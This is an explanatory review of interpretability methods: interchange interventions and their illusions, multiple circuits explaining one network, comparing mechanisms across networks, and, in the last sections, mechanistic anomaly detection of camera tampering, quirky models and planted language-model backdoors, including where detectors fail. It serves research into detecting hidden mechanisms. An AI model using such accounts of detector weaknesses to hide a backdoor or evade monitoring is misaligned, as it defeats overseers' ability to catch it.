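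Wu and colleagues also object to measuring the change in preference instead of IIA. A patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the model's preference without changing its answer. The direction in the MLP layer had an IIA of only about 4 per cent, so an evaluator who looked at IIA would not have been misled. In their own experiments, Wu and colleagues found an IIA of 70 per cent in the residual stream and 4 per cent in the MLP activations, and they treat the MLP result as a failure to find anything.

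The remaining objection concerns Makelov and colleagues' experiments on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so it only had to make the model return the source's answer and would probably not work for other facts. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on separate ones.

These objections weaken the evidence that the illusion is common in real models, but they don't remove the problem in the three-unit network, where the misleading direction passes on every pair. No ordinary input to that network can produce the patched state (3, 2, 1). *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) divides such states into harmless ones, which don't affect behaviour, and harmful ones, which activate hidden pathways. A pathway that only the patch opens can't explain the network's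 answer to an ordinary input, though it may reveal other things about the network.

### When a part has more effect than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, proposed comparing learned directions with a copy of the whole state at the same place. Copying the whole state involves no training and transfers everything the network computed there. A learned direction is only part of that state, yet it often changes the output more than the full copy does.

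Copying part of a network's state from one run to another can change the output more than copying all of it. Suppose the output is the sum of two units, and the source run differs from the base run only in the first unit, which is higher by 1. Copying the whole state into the base run raises the output by 1. Copying only along a direction tilted 22.5 degrees from the first unit towards the second raises it by 1.21, because this also changes the second unit, which is the same in both runs. Copying the rest of the state, at right angles to that direction, would lower the output by 0.21. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that the effects of such parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole, so a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. If the output depended on the second unit alone, copying the whole state would have no effect but copying along the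 tilted direction still would, which is Makelov and colleagues' case of a dormant pathway.

The usual training objective for DAS, cross-entropy, keeps rewarding a stronger preference for the predicted answer, so it tends to select these directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz first measured this in the last state before the output, where copying the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. Across 14 models, the learned direction had a larger effect than replacing the input in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, typically between 1.6 and 3 times as large. When they changed only the objective, to match the effect of replacing the input, the typical gap fell to 3 per cent.

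In six smaller models, the learned effect was larger than the whole-state effect at 16,489 of 18,221 places. Changing the objective to match the whole-state effect again removed most of the excess. In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B judged a film review after the researchers had reversed its sentiment. Copying the whole state at the verb in layer 10 produced 9 per cent of the full change in the model's judgement, while the learned direction produced 86 per cent. When the researchers held the model's attention patterns fixed, the learned effect fell to 9 per cent. Most of it had come from drawing attention to a word, which the copied state alone would not have done.

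IIA can show the same inflation. At 8,800 of those 16,489 places, the learned direction produced the predicted answer significantly more often than the whole state did. But when both produce that answer on every pair, IIA can't show how much further the learned direction moved the output.

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps for anyone who reports a learned effect:

1. Measure the effect of copying the whole state at the same place, both alone and together with one other region of the layer, and use whichever is larger.
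2. Divide the learned effect by this reference. If the result is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective and don't count it as stronger evidence.
3. If copying the whole state has no clear effect, don't take the learned effect as evidence that the network uses that place.

They also advise repeating the patch with attention held fixed. Step 3 applied at 4,300 places inside the smaller models, but most of the learned effects there were small. The reference can miss effects that depend on three or more regions together, so a place that fails the check may still matter.

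The misleading MLP direction in GPT-2 fails this check because the whole layer didn't shift the output the expected way. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues considered genuine also exceeded its reference, though by less. It reduced the preference for the right name by 140.7 per cent, compared with 123.6 per cent for the whole state. Exceeding the reference therefore doesn't prove that a direction is false.

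A direction can be misleading even when there is no excess. In the three-unit network, copying the misleading direction and copying the whole state both change the output from 1 to 5, so the check misses the error. Copying the units one at a time exposes it, because neither of the first two units changes the output on its own. In a large model, where a learned direction may combine thousands of units, researchers need independent evidence about the circuit, such as the evidence Makelov and colleagues had for the names.

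## If several explanations pass the tests, can mechanisms still be compared?

Good evidence for one explanation doesn't rule out others. Researchers call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that satisfies the chosen criteria, and comparisons between networks depend on identifiability. Suppose one algorithm passes every test on the first network and a different algorithm passes every test on the second. The networks may have different mechanisms, or both algorithms might pass on both networks and the evaluator tried only one on each.

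### Counting the explanations for one small network

In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues tried to find every explanation for some very small networks. One network computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It had four possible inputs and so few units that a computer could check every candidate explanation.

The researchers searched in the two ways that people usually explain networks:

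1. **Circuit first.** Try every combination of units and connections, and keep the circuits that still give the right answers on their own. Then list the logical steps that each circuit's units could be carrying out.
2. **Algorithm first.** Write down an algorithm for XOR and try every way of mapping its steps onto the network. Keep the mappings with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100 per cent.

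The first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in total. The second found 159 perfect mappings for two rival algorithms.

One circuit can have many readings because someone has to decide which activation values count as "true". For example, a unit whose activation is high unless both inputs are 0 computes "at least one input is 1" if high means true, but "neither input is 1" if low means true. The function we assign to the next unit then changes to match. Five units with two readings each would give 32 readings of the same circuit.

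Some of these readings are little more than different names for the same computation, so the total overstates how much the explanations disagree. The competing algorithms are harder to dismiss because swapping activations is supposed to distinguish such algorithms, yet both passed that test perfectly.

Larger networks generally had more explanations that passed. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, but usually left more than one. Méloux and colleagues caution that these are toy models. A large language model has far more units, which would tend to raise the number of explanations, but it has also learned far more tasks, which would tend to lower it, so nobody can predict the number from these counts.

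### When either of two paths is enough

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper about the statistics of explaining networks, shows how several circuits can pass the tests in a network with two units. Units A and B each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1, so either unit alone is enough to produce the right answer.

The circuit could plausibly be A alone, B alone, or both. To test a circuit, researchers set every unit outside it to 0 and check the output. All three candidates pass, but they lead to different predictions about what happens if someone changes a unit while the input is 0.

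| | Outputs for inputs 0 and 1 | Input 0, with A set to 1 | Input 0, with B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network | 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A alone | 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B alone | 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both units, A and B, predicts every result. Choosing the smallest circuit would have left a tie between two wrong answers, A alone and B alone.

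The paper calls this overdetermination, which means that several causes are each enough to produce an effect. It distinguishes this from underspecification, in which the data fit many explanations because the method allows too many. Researchers can reduce underspecification by allowing fewer kinds of explanation, but overdetermination requires more tests, such as the extra interventions in the table. Adding tests can shrink the set of explanations that pass perfectly and never enlarges it, but in a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the remaining ones.

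### Different circuits in the same language model

Researchers can't check every circuit in a language model, so they usually search for one good circuit. A common search algorithm, ACDC, goes through the model's connections and removes those that make little difference to the output. If two connections can replace each other, the algorithm may remove either one, and a tiny difference in the data can determine which.

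Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested whether circuits that look different also work differently. They gave five models from Pythia, a family of open language models, a simple copying task. After seeing a sequence such as A B C D and later A B C, the model should answer D. They made four versions of the task, ranging from rare words to common ones, and a control version that mixed them. They ran ACDC three times on each version in each model, producing 75 circuits.

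ACDC found larger circuits for rare words, but the connections it found only for rare words also helped with common words, and vice versa. Someone who compared only the circuits' structure might have concluded that the models copy rare words in a special way. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most versions were enough to achieve at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches with words of the same frequency produced different circuits.

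To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt when given one cue and to ignore the prompt and answer from memory when given another. They removed components from six of these networks to confirm that the two rules relied on different parts. The tests then found differences in both the structure and the function of the circuits. Because the tests detected a functional difference here, their failure to find one between rare and common words is informative, although the study did not look for differences within a single component.

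Different circuits are not always interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven reasonable analysis choices, and the resulting circuits worked differently. An evaluator therefore has to test each circuit under the conditions that produced the others. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) recommends repeating the search on resampled data and reporting how much the circuit changes.

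*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect many circuits by proving that several with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. For example, if a model adds up contributions of 1, 2, 3 and 4 from four components and gives the right answer whenever the total is above 4, the pairs 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 are each enough. Both total 5, and they share no components. Twenty components have more than a million combinations, and far more of these will have nearly equal totals.

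Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, looked for such alternatives among small groups of units in three language models. Yavuz used two-step questions, such as what the capital is of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 MLP units and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first step alone. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then ranked the intermediate answer (France, in this example) above the final one (Paris). Replacing the activations of 12 random units never had this effect.

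Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the twelve units. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no units in common could each switch the model's preference, so calling either one "the" units responsible for the answer would be misleading. Such pairs existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model only weakly preferred the right answer, but in only 4 of the 13 where its preference was stronger. Yavuz chose the cutoff between weak and stronger preferences after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs a fresh test.

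Another of Yavuz's experiments shows that a group of units can affect a model's answers without carrying the information that distinguishes one question from another. On simple questions about capitals, setting 12 selected units to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent. Replacing their activations with those from other questions about capitals had almost no effect. The units supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed for every question.

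### Any algorithm fits if the map is flexible enough

Distributed alignment search restricts its map between activations and variables to a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if researchers allow any reversible map, however complicated. They proved that some map will then match any network to any algorithm for its task, with an IIA of 100 per cent. The theorem has five assumptions:

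- Someone could list the possible inputs one by one, even if the list never ended. This is true of all finite texts, for example.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, there is some pattern of activations that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network gives the right answers on the task.

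The map can work like a lookup table. Suppose a network adds three numbers by computing a + b first, and a researcher wants to show that it computes b + c first. Each input has its own pattern of activations, so the map can label the pattern for (1, 2, 3) as "b + c = 5". The researcher then swaps in "b + c = 14" from the input (4, 5, 9). The algorithm's output is now 1 + 14 = 15, so the map converts the new label into a pattern of activations that makes the network output 15. The third assumption guarantees that such a pattern exists. The swap succeeds even though the network never added b and c.

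Sutter and colleagues describe such a map as an extreme form of overfitting, because building it requires perfect knowledge of the network and the algorithm. The theorem doesn't prove that training could find the map or that the map would work on new inputs, so the researchers ran experiments with maps of different complexity.

One experiment used a small network trained on the two-pair matching task from the previous section. With a linear map, the algorithm that checks each pair separately fitted the first two layers much better than the third, which seemed to show where the network kept the results of the two checks. With a flexible non-linear map, the algorithm fitted every layer almost perfectly, so the fit no longer indicated where those results were kept. A flexible map even reached an IIA of over 80 per cent on an untrained network with random weights.

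The researchers then tested Pythia models on sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John. Their algorithm uses the order of the names to pick the right name. With a non-linear map, IIA was 100 per cent on untrained models of every size, although these models can't do the task. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map fitted the model almost perfectly from the start.

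An untrained model can't be running the algorithm, so the map must have supplied the solution. These results also go beyond the theorem, which assumes the network gives correct answers.

Testing on new kinds of input can expose some of these maps. IIA was low when Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing. Training also failed to find some maps that should exist according to the theorem. For an algorithm that copies the first item in the matching task, IIA stayed around 50 per cent with every kind of map. The researchers suspect that their non-linear map was too small to do better.

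### What a linear map gains and assumes

Limiting the map to linear functions makes it much less able to act as a lookup table. In the largest Pythia model, the linear map's IIA rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy and approached 100 per cent only at the end of training, which is how a useful test should behave.

A linear map can still help solve the task. Sutter and colleagues found that its IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy. The misleading direction in Makelov and colleagues' three-unit network was also linear, so allowing only linear maps doesn't prevent every false match.

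The limit also relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode information along straight directions in their activations. This could be false for some variables. Suppose the activations of two units place each object at a point on a plane, with the angle showing its colour and the distance from the centre showing its shape. Changing the shape alone would mean moving the point towards or away from the centre, and the direction of that movement depends on the colour, so no single straight direction represents shape.

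*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported that nobody had yet found a large pretrained language model that encodes a causally relevant variable non-linearly. But smaller recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols learned "onion" representations that no linear map could describe. The lack of examples in large models is also weak evidence that none exist if most researchers look only for linear encodings.

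Sutter and colleagues call this problem the non-linear representation dilemma. A linear map may miss what a network is doing, but a sufficiently flexible map can find almost any mechanism. They know of no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow, and advise judging each case separately.

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) suggests three precautions: giving each variable its own part of the network, checking that the map doesn't ignore real causal effects, and changing several variables at once. According to the paper, these reduce the problem but don't remove it. Srinivas, in *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals*, proposes instead changing how developers train networks, so that the internals are less arbitrary. It is an open question which constraints would achieve this.

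### Dead salmon and random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had tested so many places that some appeared to respond by chance, and the analysis did not correct for this.

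An explanation of an untrained network is a similar kind of false result. The paper therefore recommends applying each method to random versions of the network as well as to the real one. If B random networks are tested, the p-value is

(1 + the number of random networks that score at least as well as the real one) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, none of which matches the real one, this is 1/21, or about 0.048.

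The choice of comparison can change the conclusion. The paper trained probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the activations of BERT, an older language model. The probes did better than guessing at every layer, but they didn't do significantly better at any layer than probes trained on 100 random versions of BERT. For identifying parts of speech, only probes trained on the middle layers beat those trained on the random versions.

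The other layers may still contain information about parts of speech, because much of it is already in the initial encoding of each word and survives a pass through random layers. The comparison separates what the trained layers add from what the initial encoding already contained.

Random networks would also expose the flexible maps that fitted untrained Pythia models perfectly. But they don't solve the problem of multiple explanations, because several incompatible explanations may all fit the real network better than they fit random ones. The paper therefore asks researchers to do more:

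- State what the explanation should predict, which kinds of explanation they considered, and how they measured errors.
- Repeat the analysis with different data, starting weights and methods, and report how much the result varies.
- If several explanations pass, report all of them instead of choosing one.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Some researchers see less of a problem here because they don't expect a network to have one true explanation. In this pragmatic view, which *Dead Salmons* shares, an explanation is a simplified model of the network, and it is good if it helps people predict and control what the network does.

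In the network with two units, someone who wants to predict ordinary outputs can use the circuit with A alone, which is always right about them. Someone who wants to turn the behaviour off will fail with this circuit, because B still produces the answer after they remove A. A pragmatist can therefore accept several explanations for one purpose and reject some of them for another.

Other researchers believe that a network really runs one particular algorithm. According to the paper, they still need evidence that singles out that algorithm, so they can't avoid the question of identifiability either.

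An evaluator may not need to settle on a single explanation if all the ones that pass agree about the cases that matter. Suppose ten explanations fit the shape-sorter, and all ten predict that it will put a blue square with the squares. The evaluator can rely on that prediction without choosing between them. If half predict the opposite, the evaluator can test the network on a blue square. The problem is harder when the explanations disagree about inputs that nobody has thought to test.

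### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

An evaluator may also want to know whether two networks share a mechanism without having to identify it. Sun and Toneva (2026) developed a method for this in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They count two explanations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. This means comparing whole families of networks, so it matters less that a single network can have many explanations.

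Their measure is called congruity:

1. In each network, find components that don't affect its answers on the task.
2. Make new versions of each network by changing or removing some of those components. The versions should all share the original network's mechanism.
3. Pick two versions of the first network and two of the second, and record their activations on the same inputs.
4. Take a version of the first network. Check whether its activations are at least as similar to those of its sibling, the other version of the same network, as to those of a version of the second network. Similarity here means how well a linear map can convert each set of activations into the other. Score 1 if the sibling is at least as similar, and 0 if not.
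5. Do the same starting from a version of the second network, and add the two scores.
6. Repeat this for n rounds. If the total score is s, then congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the mechanisms differ, siblings should always be more similar. Each round then scores 2, so s/n = 2 and congruity is 0. If the mechanisms are the same, siblings should be more similar about half the time. The average round then scores 1, so congruity is 1. If siblings are more similar in 15 of the 20 comparisons in ten rounds, s/n = 1.5 and congruity is 0.5.

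Congruity compares the difference between two networks with the differences among versions of the same network. This addresses one weakness of RSA and CKA, which don't show how low a score has to be before it suggests a different mechanism.

Sun and Toneva first tested it on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs for this. Four began by sorting the list, and one of these then checked whether odd and even numbers alternated. The other two looked for repeated numbers without sorting. One of them replaced each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list. With a list of three, this turns (3, 1, 2) into (2, 0, 1), which has no repeats, and (1, 2, 2) into (0, 1, 1), which repeats 1.

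The researchers converted each program into a transformer, then trained 100 varied networks to match it, including when they intervened on its intermediate steps. All 600 networks were at least 96 per cent accurate. Congruity was high between networks that ran the same program. It averaged 0.43 among the four sorting programs and 0.01 between the sorting programs and the other two. It therefore separated the sorting programs from the other two almost completely, and also showed that the sorting programs had something in common.

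The networks had two to six layers and varied greatly in width, so the result did not depend on networks with the same program having the same design. Both families of programs are correct, so low congruity between them does not show that either uses a shortcut.

### GPT-2 and Pythia

Sun and Toneva then applied congruity to the task of naming the person who receives something. Jack Merullo and colleagues had found that the small and medium versions of GPT-2 use the same circuit for this task. Curt Tigges and colleagues had found that Pythia models of different sizes also share a circuit, but one that differs from GPT-2's.

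For each model, Sun and Toneva made ten versions by replacing the outputs of attention heads outside the known circuit with those heads' outputs on a sentence in which the two names were swapped. They compared the versions' activations on 200 sentences. Average congruity was 0.73 within one family of models and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between the families.

This agrees with the earlier findings, but it is weaker evidence than the test with known programs. Besides a circuit for this task, models in one family share training data and much of their design, and either could make their activations similar. To rule this out, researchers would need models from one family that solve the task differently, or models from different families that solve it the same way. Two of the Pythia models also had unusually high congruity with a GPT-2 model, and Sun and Toneva could only suggest as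 an explanation that some of the models' attention heads might be alike.

Pythia-2.8B had high congruity with Pythia-160M on this task. If the method is reliable, researchers might study the smaller model and apply their explanation to the larger one, which could save a lot of work.

### What congruity takes for granted

Researchers can make new versions of a network only if they know which components don't matter. In the GPT-2 and Pythia test, they knew this from circuits that other researchers had already found. Sun and Toneva point out that the method doesn't need a complete minimal circuit, only a set of components that researchers can safely change. But redundancy can make even that set hard to find. In the network with two units, each unit looks unimportant on its own, but removing both would destroy the behaviour.

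The choice of changes also sets the level at which the method compares networks. If researchers allow only changes that preserve every step of a sorting method, bubble sort and merge sort would belong to different families. If they allow any change that still leaves the list sorted at a certain point, the two could belong to the same family. Sun and Toneva accept that the level depends entirely on these choices. Two researchers could reach different conclusions about the same networks without either making a mistake.

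Sun and Toneva prove a connection between activations and mechanisms, but it depends on these choices too. If d is the difference between two networks' representations, the distance between their explanations is at least

(d − slack) / (L + 1)

The slack allows for differences in the networks' outputs and for imperfect representations. L measures how sharply a representation can change when the circuit changes slightly. A large enough difference in representation therefore implies a difference in explanation. The converse guarantee, that similar representations imply similar explanations, is weaker if an explanation allows very different implementations. Braun and colleagues used their elephant networks to show how much representations can vary when only the function is fixed.

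The congruity formula can also give a high score to two networks whose versions are easy to tell apart. Suppose the versions of one network are almost identical, while those of another differ greatly from one another and surround the first group. Each version of the first network is closest to another version of the same network, so that comparison always scores 1. Each version of the second may be closer to the first network's versions than to the others of its own, so that comparison always scores 0. The two scores then add up to 1 in every round, and congruity is 1. An evaluator should therefore look at the two comparisons separately before combining them.

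Scores from different tasks are also hard to compare. In another experiment, Sun and Toneva compared how GPT-2 identifies parts of speech with how it predicts the next word in ordinary text. Congruity was 0.48 even when they included every kind of word, higher than the average among the four sorting programs. A score of 0.48 could therefore be a baseline on one task but indicate closely related algorithms on another.

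An evaluator can't tell from high congruity whether the shared mechanism is sound. Two networks that sort by colour should have high congruity, and both would fail on a blue square. The method is more useful if researchers understand one of the networks well enough to know where it will fail, because they can then look for the same failures in the other.

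## Can a single answer be flagged as produced in an unusual way?

Congruity compares two networks over many inputs, but an evaluator often has only one network and one new answer, and wants to know whether the network produced it in the same way as earlier answers that were sound. Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed mechanistic anomaly detection for this problem in 2022, in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of finding information that a model has computed but that its output doesn't show.

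### The diamond and the cameras

Suppose a diamond is in a vault with several cameras, and a model predicts what the cameras will show over the next hour. If the predicted pictures show the diamond in place, the model may have predicted that it will stay there. Or it may have predicted that someone will steal it and tamper with the cameras. The pictures are the same in both cases. ARC's proposal has three steps:

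1. Collect a trusted set of inputs on which the diamond appears safe and really is safe.
2. Find an explanation of how the model's computation produces that prediction on the trusted set.
3. When a new input leads to the same prediction, check whether the explanation still covers it. If not, flag the prediction.

For example, the explanation might be that the picture stays the same because light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a perfect-looking fake between two frames, the picture still doesn't change, but the atoms do, so the explanation no longer applies.

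The evaluator looks for unusual processing, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. A model can process an ordinary-seeming input in an unusual way, and it may process a strange input through its usual mechanism.

Nobody has to understand the explanation in step 2. A computer could record which parts of the network account for the prediction on the trusted set, and flag an answer when some other part becomes important. The evaluator wouldn't need to label that part "camera tampering" or even suspect that tampering was possible, whereas a contrast test requires them to guess the shortcut first. However, two explanations may fit the trusted set equally well and disagree about the new input. ARC also had no adequate definition of an explanation, so the detectors that researchers have tested use statistical substitutes.

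### Unusual reasons that are sound

A flagged mechanism is different but not necessarily wrong. If the trusted set contains no attempts to steal the diamond, and the model now predicts that a clever defence will stop a robber, the diamond is safe for a new reason. ARC accepts that its method might flag this defence just as it flags tampering.

Adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond, might help. Both sensors give normal readings when the diamond is safe, but a robber who steals it has to fake each reading separately. An evaluator could therefore check whether the diamond's safety caused both readings. ARC mostly set this idea aside until it had a better account of explanations. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) turned the sensor problem into practical tests for language models, with several measurements for each case.

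Some mechanisms may also be too hard to tell apart. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* gives the example of the Fermat test for whether a number n is prime. The test is to pick a smaller number a and check whether aⁿ leaves the remainder a when divided by n. All primes pass for every a, but so do a few other numbers, such as 561 = 3 × 11 × 17, because of coincidences among their factors.

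Better tests can separate these numbers from primes, but someone who knows only the Fermat test has no obvious way to find those tests. ARC knew of no clear case of two distinct mechanisms that no efficient test could separate, but it put the chance that such tests always exist in a form strong enough to rule out sensor tampering at only about 20 per cent.

### Truthful Alice and fallible Bob

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tests simple detectors on models with two known ways of answering. Alex Mallen and colleagues introduced these "quirky" models, which learn to answer correctly when the prompt names Alice and to follow an unreliable rule when it names Bob. In one version of the addition task, Bob's rule adds 1 to the first digit of the sum, which gives 12 + 14 = 36. The model judges whether a given sum is true. It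 should answer "false" to 12 + 14 = 50 for both people, but for different reasons, since the correct sum is 26 and Bob's rule gives 36.

With only two names, a detector could succeed just by detecting that "Alice" was missing. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 names for truthful characters and 16 for fallible ones. The trusted set contained easy questions with four of the truthful names. The test set contained hard questions with the other twelve truthful names and twelve of the fallible ones, so a detector also had to handle a change in difficulty.

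One of the simplest detectors uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a new activation is from the average activation on the trusted set, relative to how much the trusted activations vary in that direction. A shift of 5 is large in a direction where they typically vary by 1, but small in one where they vary by 10. Other detectors compare each activation with its nearest neighbours, or estimate how much each attention head affected the answer.

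The researchers scored detectors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen Bob example looks more anomalous than a randomly chosen Alice example. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The Mahalanobis detector averaged 0.82 on Mistral 7B and 0.74 on Llama 3.1 8B, two open-weight models. A detector that also used the whole unlabelled test set scored 0.94 and 0.79. This detector would suit reviewing many answers later, but not catching the first bad one.

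Johnston and colleagues also scored detection separately on the questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector scored 0.83 on these and 0.79 on the rest, so it did not depend on a difference in the answers. This is encouraging for evaluators, but the detector may have responded to the kind of name instead of the rule. A Bob-like name could change the model's activations even if the model still worked out the answer as it does for Alice. Detection usually became harder when the researchers added more names, which suggests that the names had been helping the detector.

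### From Mistral to Llama

The averages hide large differences between tasks. The table gives the average AUROC across detectors for some of them.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Did Llama learn to answer differently for Bob? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 | Yes |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 | Yes |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 | Yes |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 | Yes |
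| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | 0.52 | Not on the hard questions |

Llama's score on the hemisphere task was low because there was little unusual behaviour to detect. Llama did learn Bob's rule for city populations, but the detectors still did no better than guessing.

When EleutherAI, the research group behind the study, looked for the cause, it found that outside arithmetic Llama was less confident than Mistral and leaned more towards the true answer even when the prompt named a Bob-like character. Llama's activations for the two kinds of character were also closer together. EleutherAI measured this separation as the squared distance between the two average activations, divided by the total variance. No detector did well when this figure was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. An evaluator cannot use it to predict whether a detector will work, because calculating it requires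 examples already labelled as anomalous.

More activation-based detectors would probably not have helped. Across tasks and layers, the scores of several such detectors correlated with one another at 0.97 or more. They correlated at only 0.60 with the scores of a detector based on the effects of attention heads, and on Llama's sentiment task the effect-based detectors did substantially better.

EleutherAI called the results discouraging because Llama was "still unambiguously quirky" on tasks where detection failed. It then lowered the work's priority. Llama was the more capable model, but comparing two models can't show whether detection generally gets harder as models improve.

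### Nudging the weights

A network's activations can also be made to look normal when its mechanism is not. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) therefore uses the weights instead. The method builds on influence functions, which estimate how much a training example affects a network's behaviour on another input. If two inputs rely on the same mechanism, changing the weights behind it should affect both.

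The effect appears in the loss, a number that is low when the network gives high probability to a particular answer. The method works as follows:

1. Record the network's answer ŷ to the new input x.
2. Make many slightly altered copies of the network by nudging its weights w at random, while keeping them close to the originals and the loss on normal examples low.
3. For each copy, record the loss on every trusted example z, and the loss on x with ŷ as the answer.
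4. Measure how closely the loss on x moves together with the loss on each trusted example, and combine the results into one score. Flag the answer if the score is low.

In symbols, the score is

Det(x) = Agg<sub>z</sub> [ Cov<sub>w</sub>( ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w) ) ]

Here ℓ is the loss, Cov is the covariance over the altered copies, and Agg combines the trusted examples, usually by averaging. Keenan and colleagues normally replace the covariance with a correlation, so that an input whose loss varies widely doesn't dominate.

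Suppose a network labels two new pictures "aeroplane", one because of the wings and the other because of a small checkerboard that someone trained it to associate with aeroplanes. The table shows made-up losses for four altered copies.

| Picture | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 | Correlation with trusted picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted aeroplane | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | – |
| New picture, wings | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 |
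| New picture, checkerboard | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |

### Sharp and flat directions

Keenan and colleagues explain why the correlation should be low for a hidden mechanism. A small change to the weights in a sharp direction quickly raises the loss on trusted examples, while even a large change in a flat direction has little effect. A hidden mechanism that used sharp directions would disturb normal answers, and ordinary tests would probably catch it. One that doesn't disturb normal answers should therefore lie mostly in flat directions.

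For small nudges, the covariance between the losses on z and x is approximately

g<sub>z</sub>ᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ g<sub>x</sub>

The gradients g<sub>z</sub> and g<sub>x</sub> measure how each loss changes with each weight. H measures how sharply the trusted loss curves in each direction, I is the identity matrix, and β and γ control the size of the nudges. If one gradient lies entirely in sharp directions and the other entirely in flat ones, the result is zero.

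The separation doesn't have to be complete. For example, suppose a network has two weights, where H is 100 for the first and 0 for the second, and β and γ are both 1. A trusted example depends only on the first weight, so its gradient is (1, 0). If the new input depends equally on both, its gradient is (1, 1), and the correlation is only about 0.1. The nudges are much larger for the second weight, where the loss is flat, so that weight causes most of the change in the loss on the new input.

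Keenan and colleagues checked the argument on a network with about 12,500 weights that recognised handwritten digits. They ranked the directions from sharpest to flattest and counted how many it took to contain 90 per cent of the gradient's squared length. It took the first 208 for normal images and the first 1,605 for images on which the network used a planted mechanism. The formula assumes that H has no completely flat directions, which is false for real networks, so they present it as a source of intuition. The formula also covers only mechanisms that do not change normal answers.

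### Results on planted backdoors

Most of the tests used backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden rule, planted during training, that produces an output of the attacker's choice when a trigger appears. BackdoorBench is a standard collection of image classifiers with backdoors. It scores a defence by

(reduction in the attack's success rate − loss of accuracy on normal images + 1) / 2

A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. When 5 per cent of the training images were altered, the best version of functional attribution that judges images one at a time averaged 0.93 over 25 combinations of attack and image collection, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. When only 0.1 per cent were altered, the scores were 0.63 and 0.59.

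The researchers set the flagging threshold at the value that gave the highest score. They did the same for the best existing defence, so the comparison is fair, but an evaluator without labelled attacks could not choose the threshold this way.

On language models, the AUROC was at least 0.98 for every backdoor tested. The table compares these results with those of activation-based detectors, measured after the models had fully learned the backdoor.

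| Model and trigger | Mahalanobis distance | Best detector based on activations | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, a fixed tag in the prompt | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, a fixed tag in the prompt | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 2 2B, a user whose biography describes a software engineer | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.98 |

These models replied to the trigger with a fixed hostile phrase, so anyone who read the reply could see something was wrong. The score also follows the loss on that phrase, which the models did not produce on trusted prompts. A low correlation could therefore come partly from the unusual words rather than the mechanism that produced them.

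A test on a quirky addition model avoids this problem, because the model answers only "true" or "false" for both Alice and Bob. A version of functional attribution that compares all the test examples at once separated the Alice and Bob examples perfectly. But the trusted and test questions were equally difficult, and simpler detectors had already done very well on addition. Testing Llama on the city populations task would be harder.

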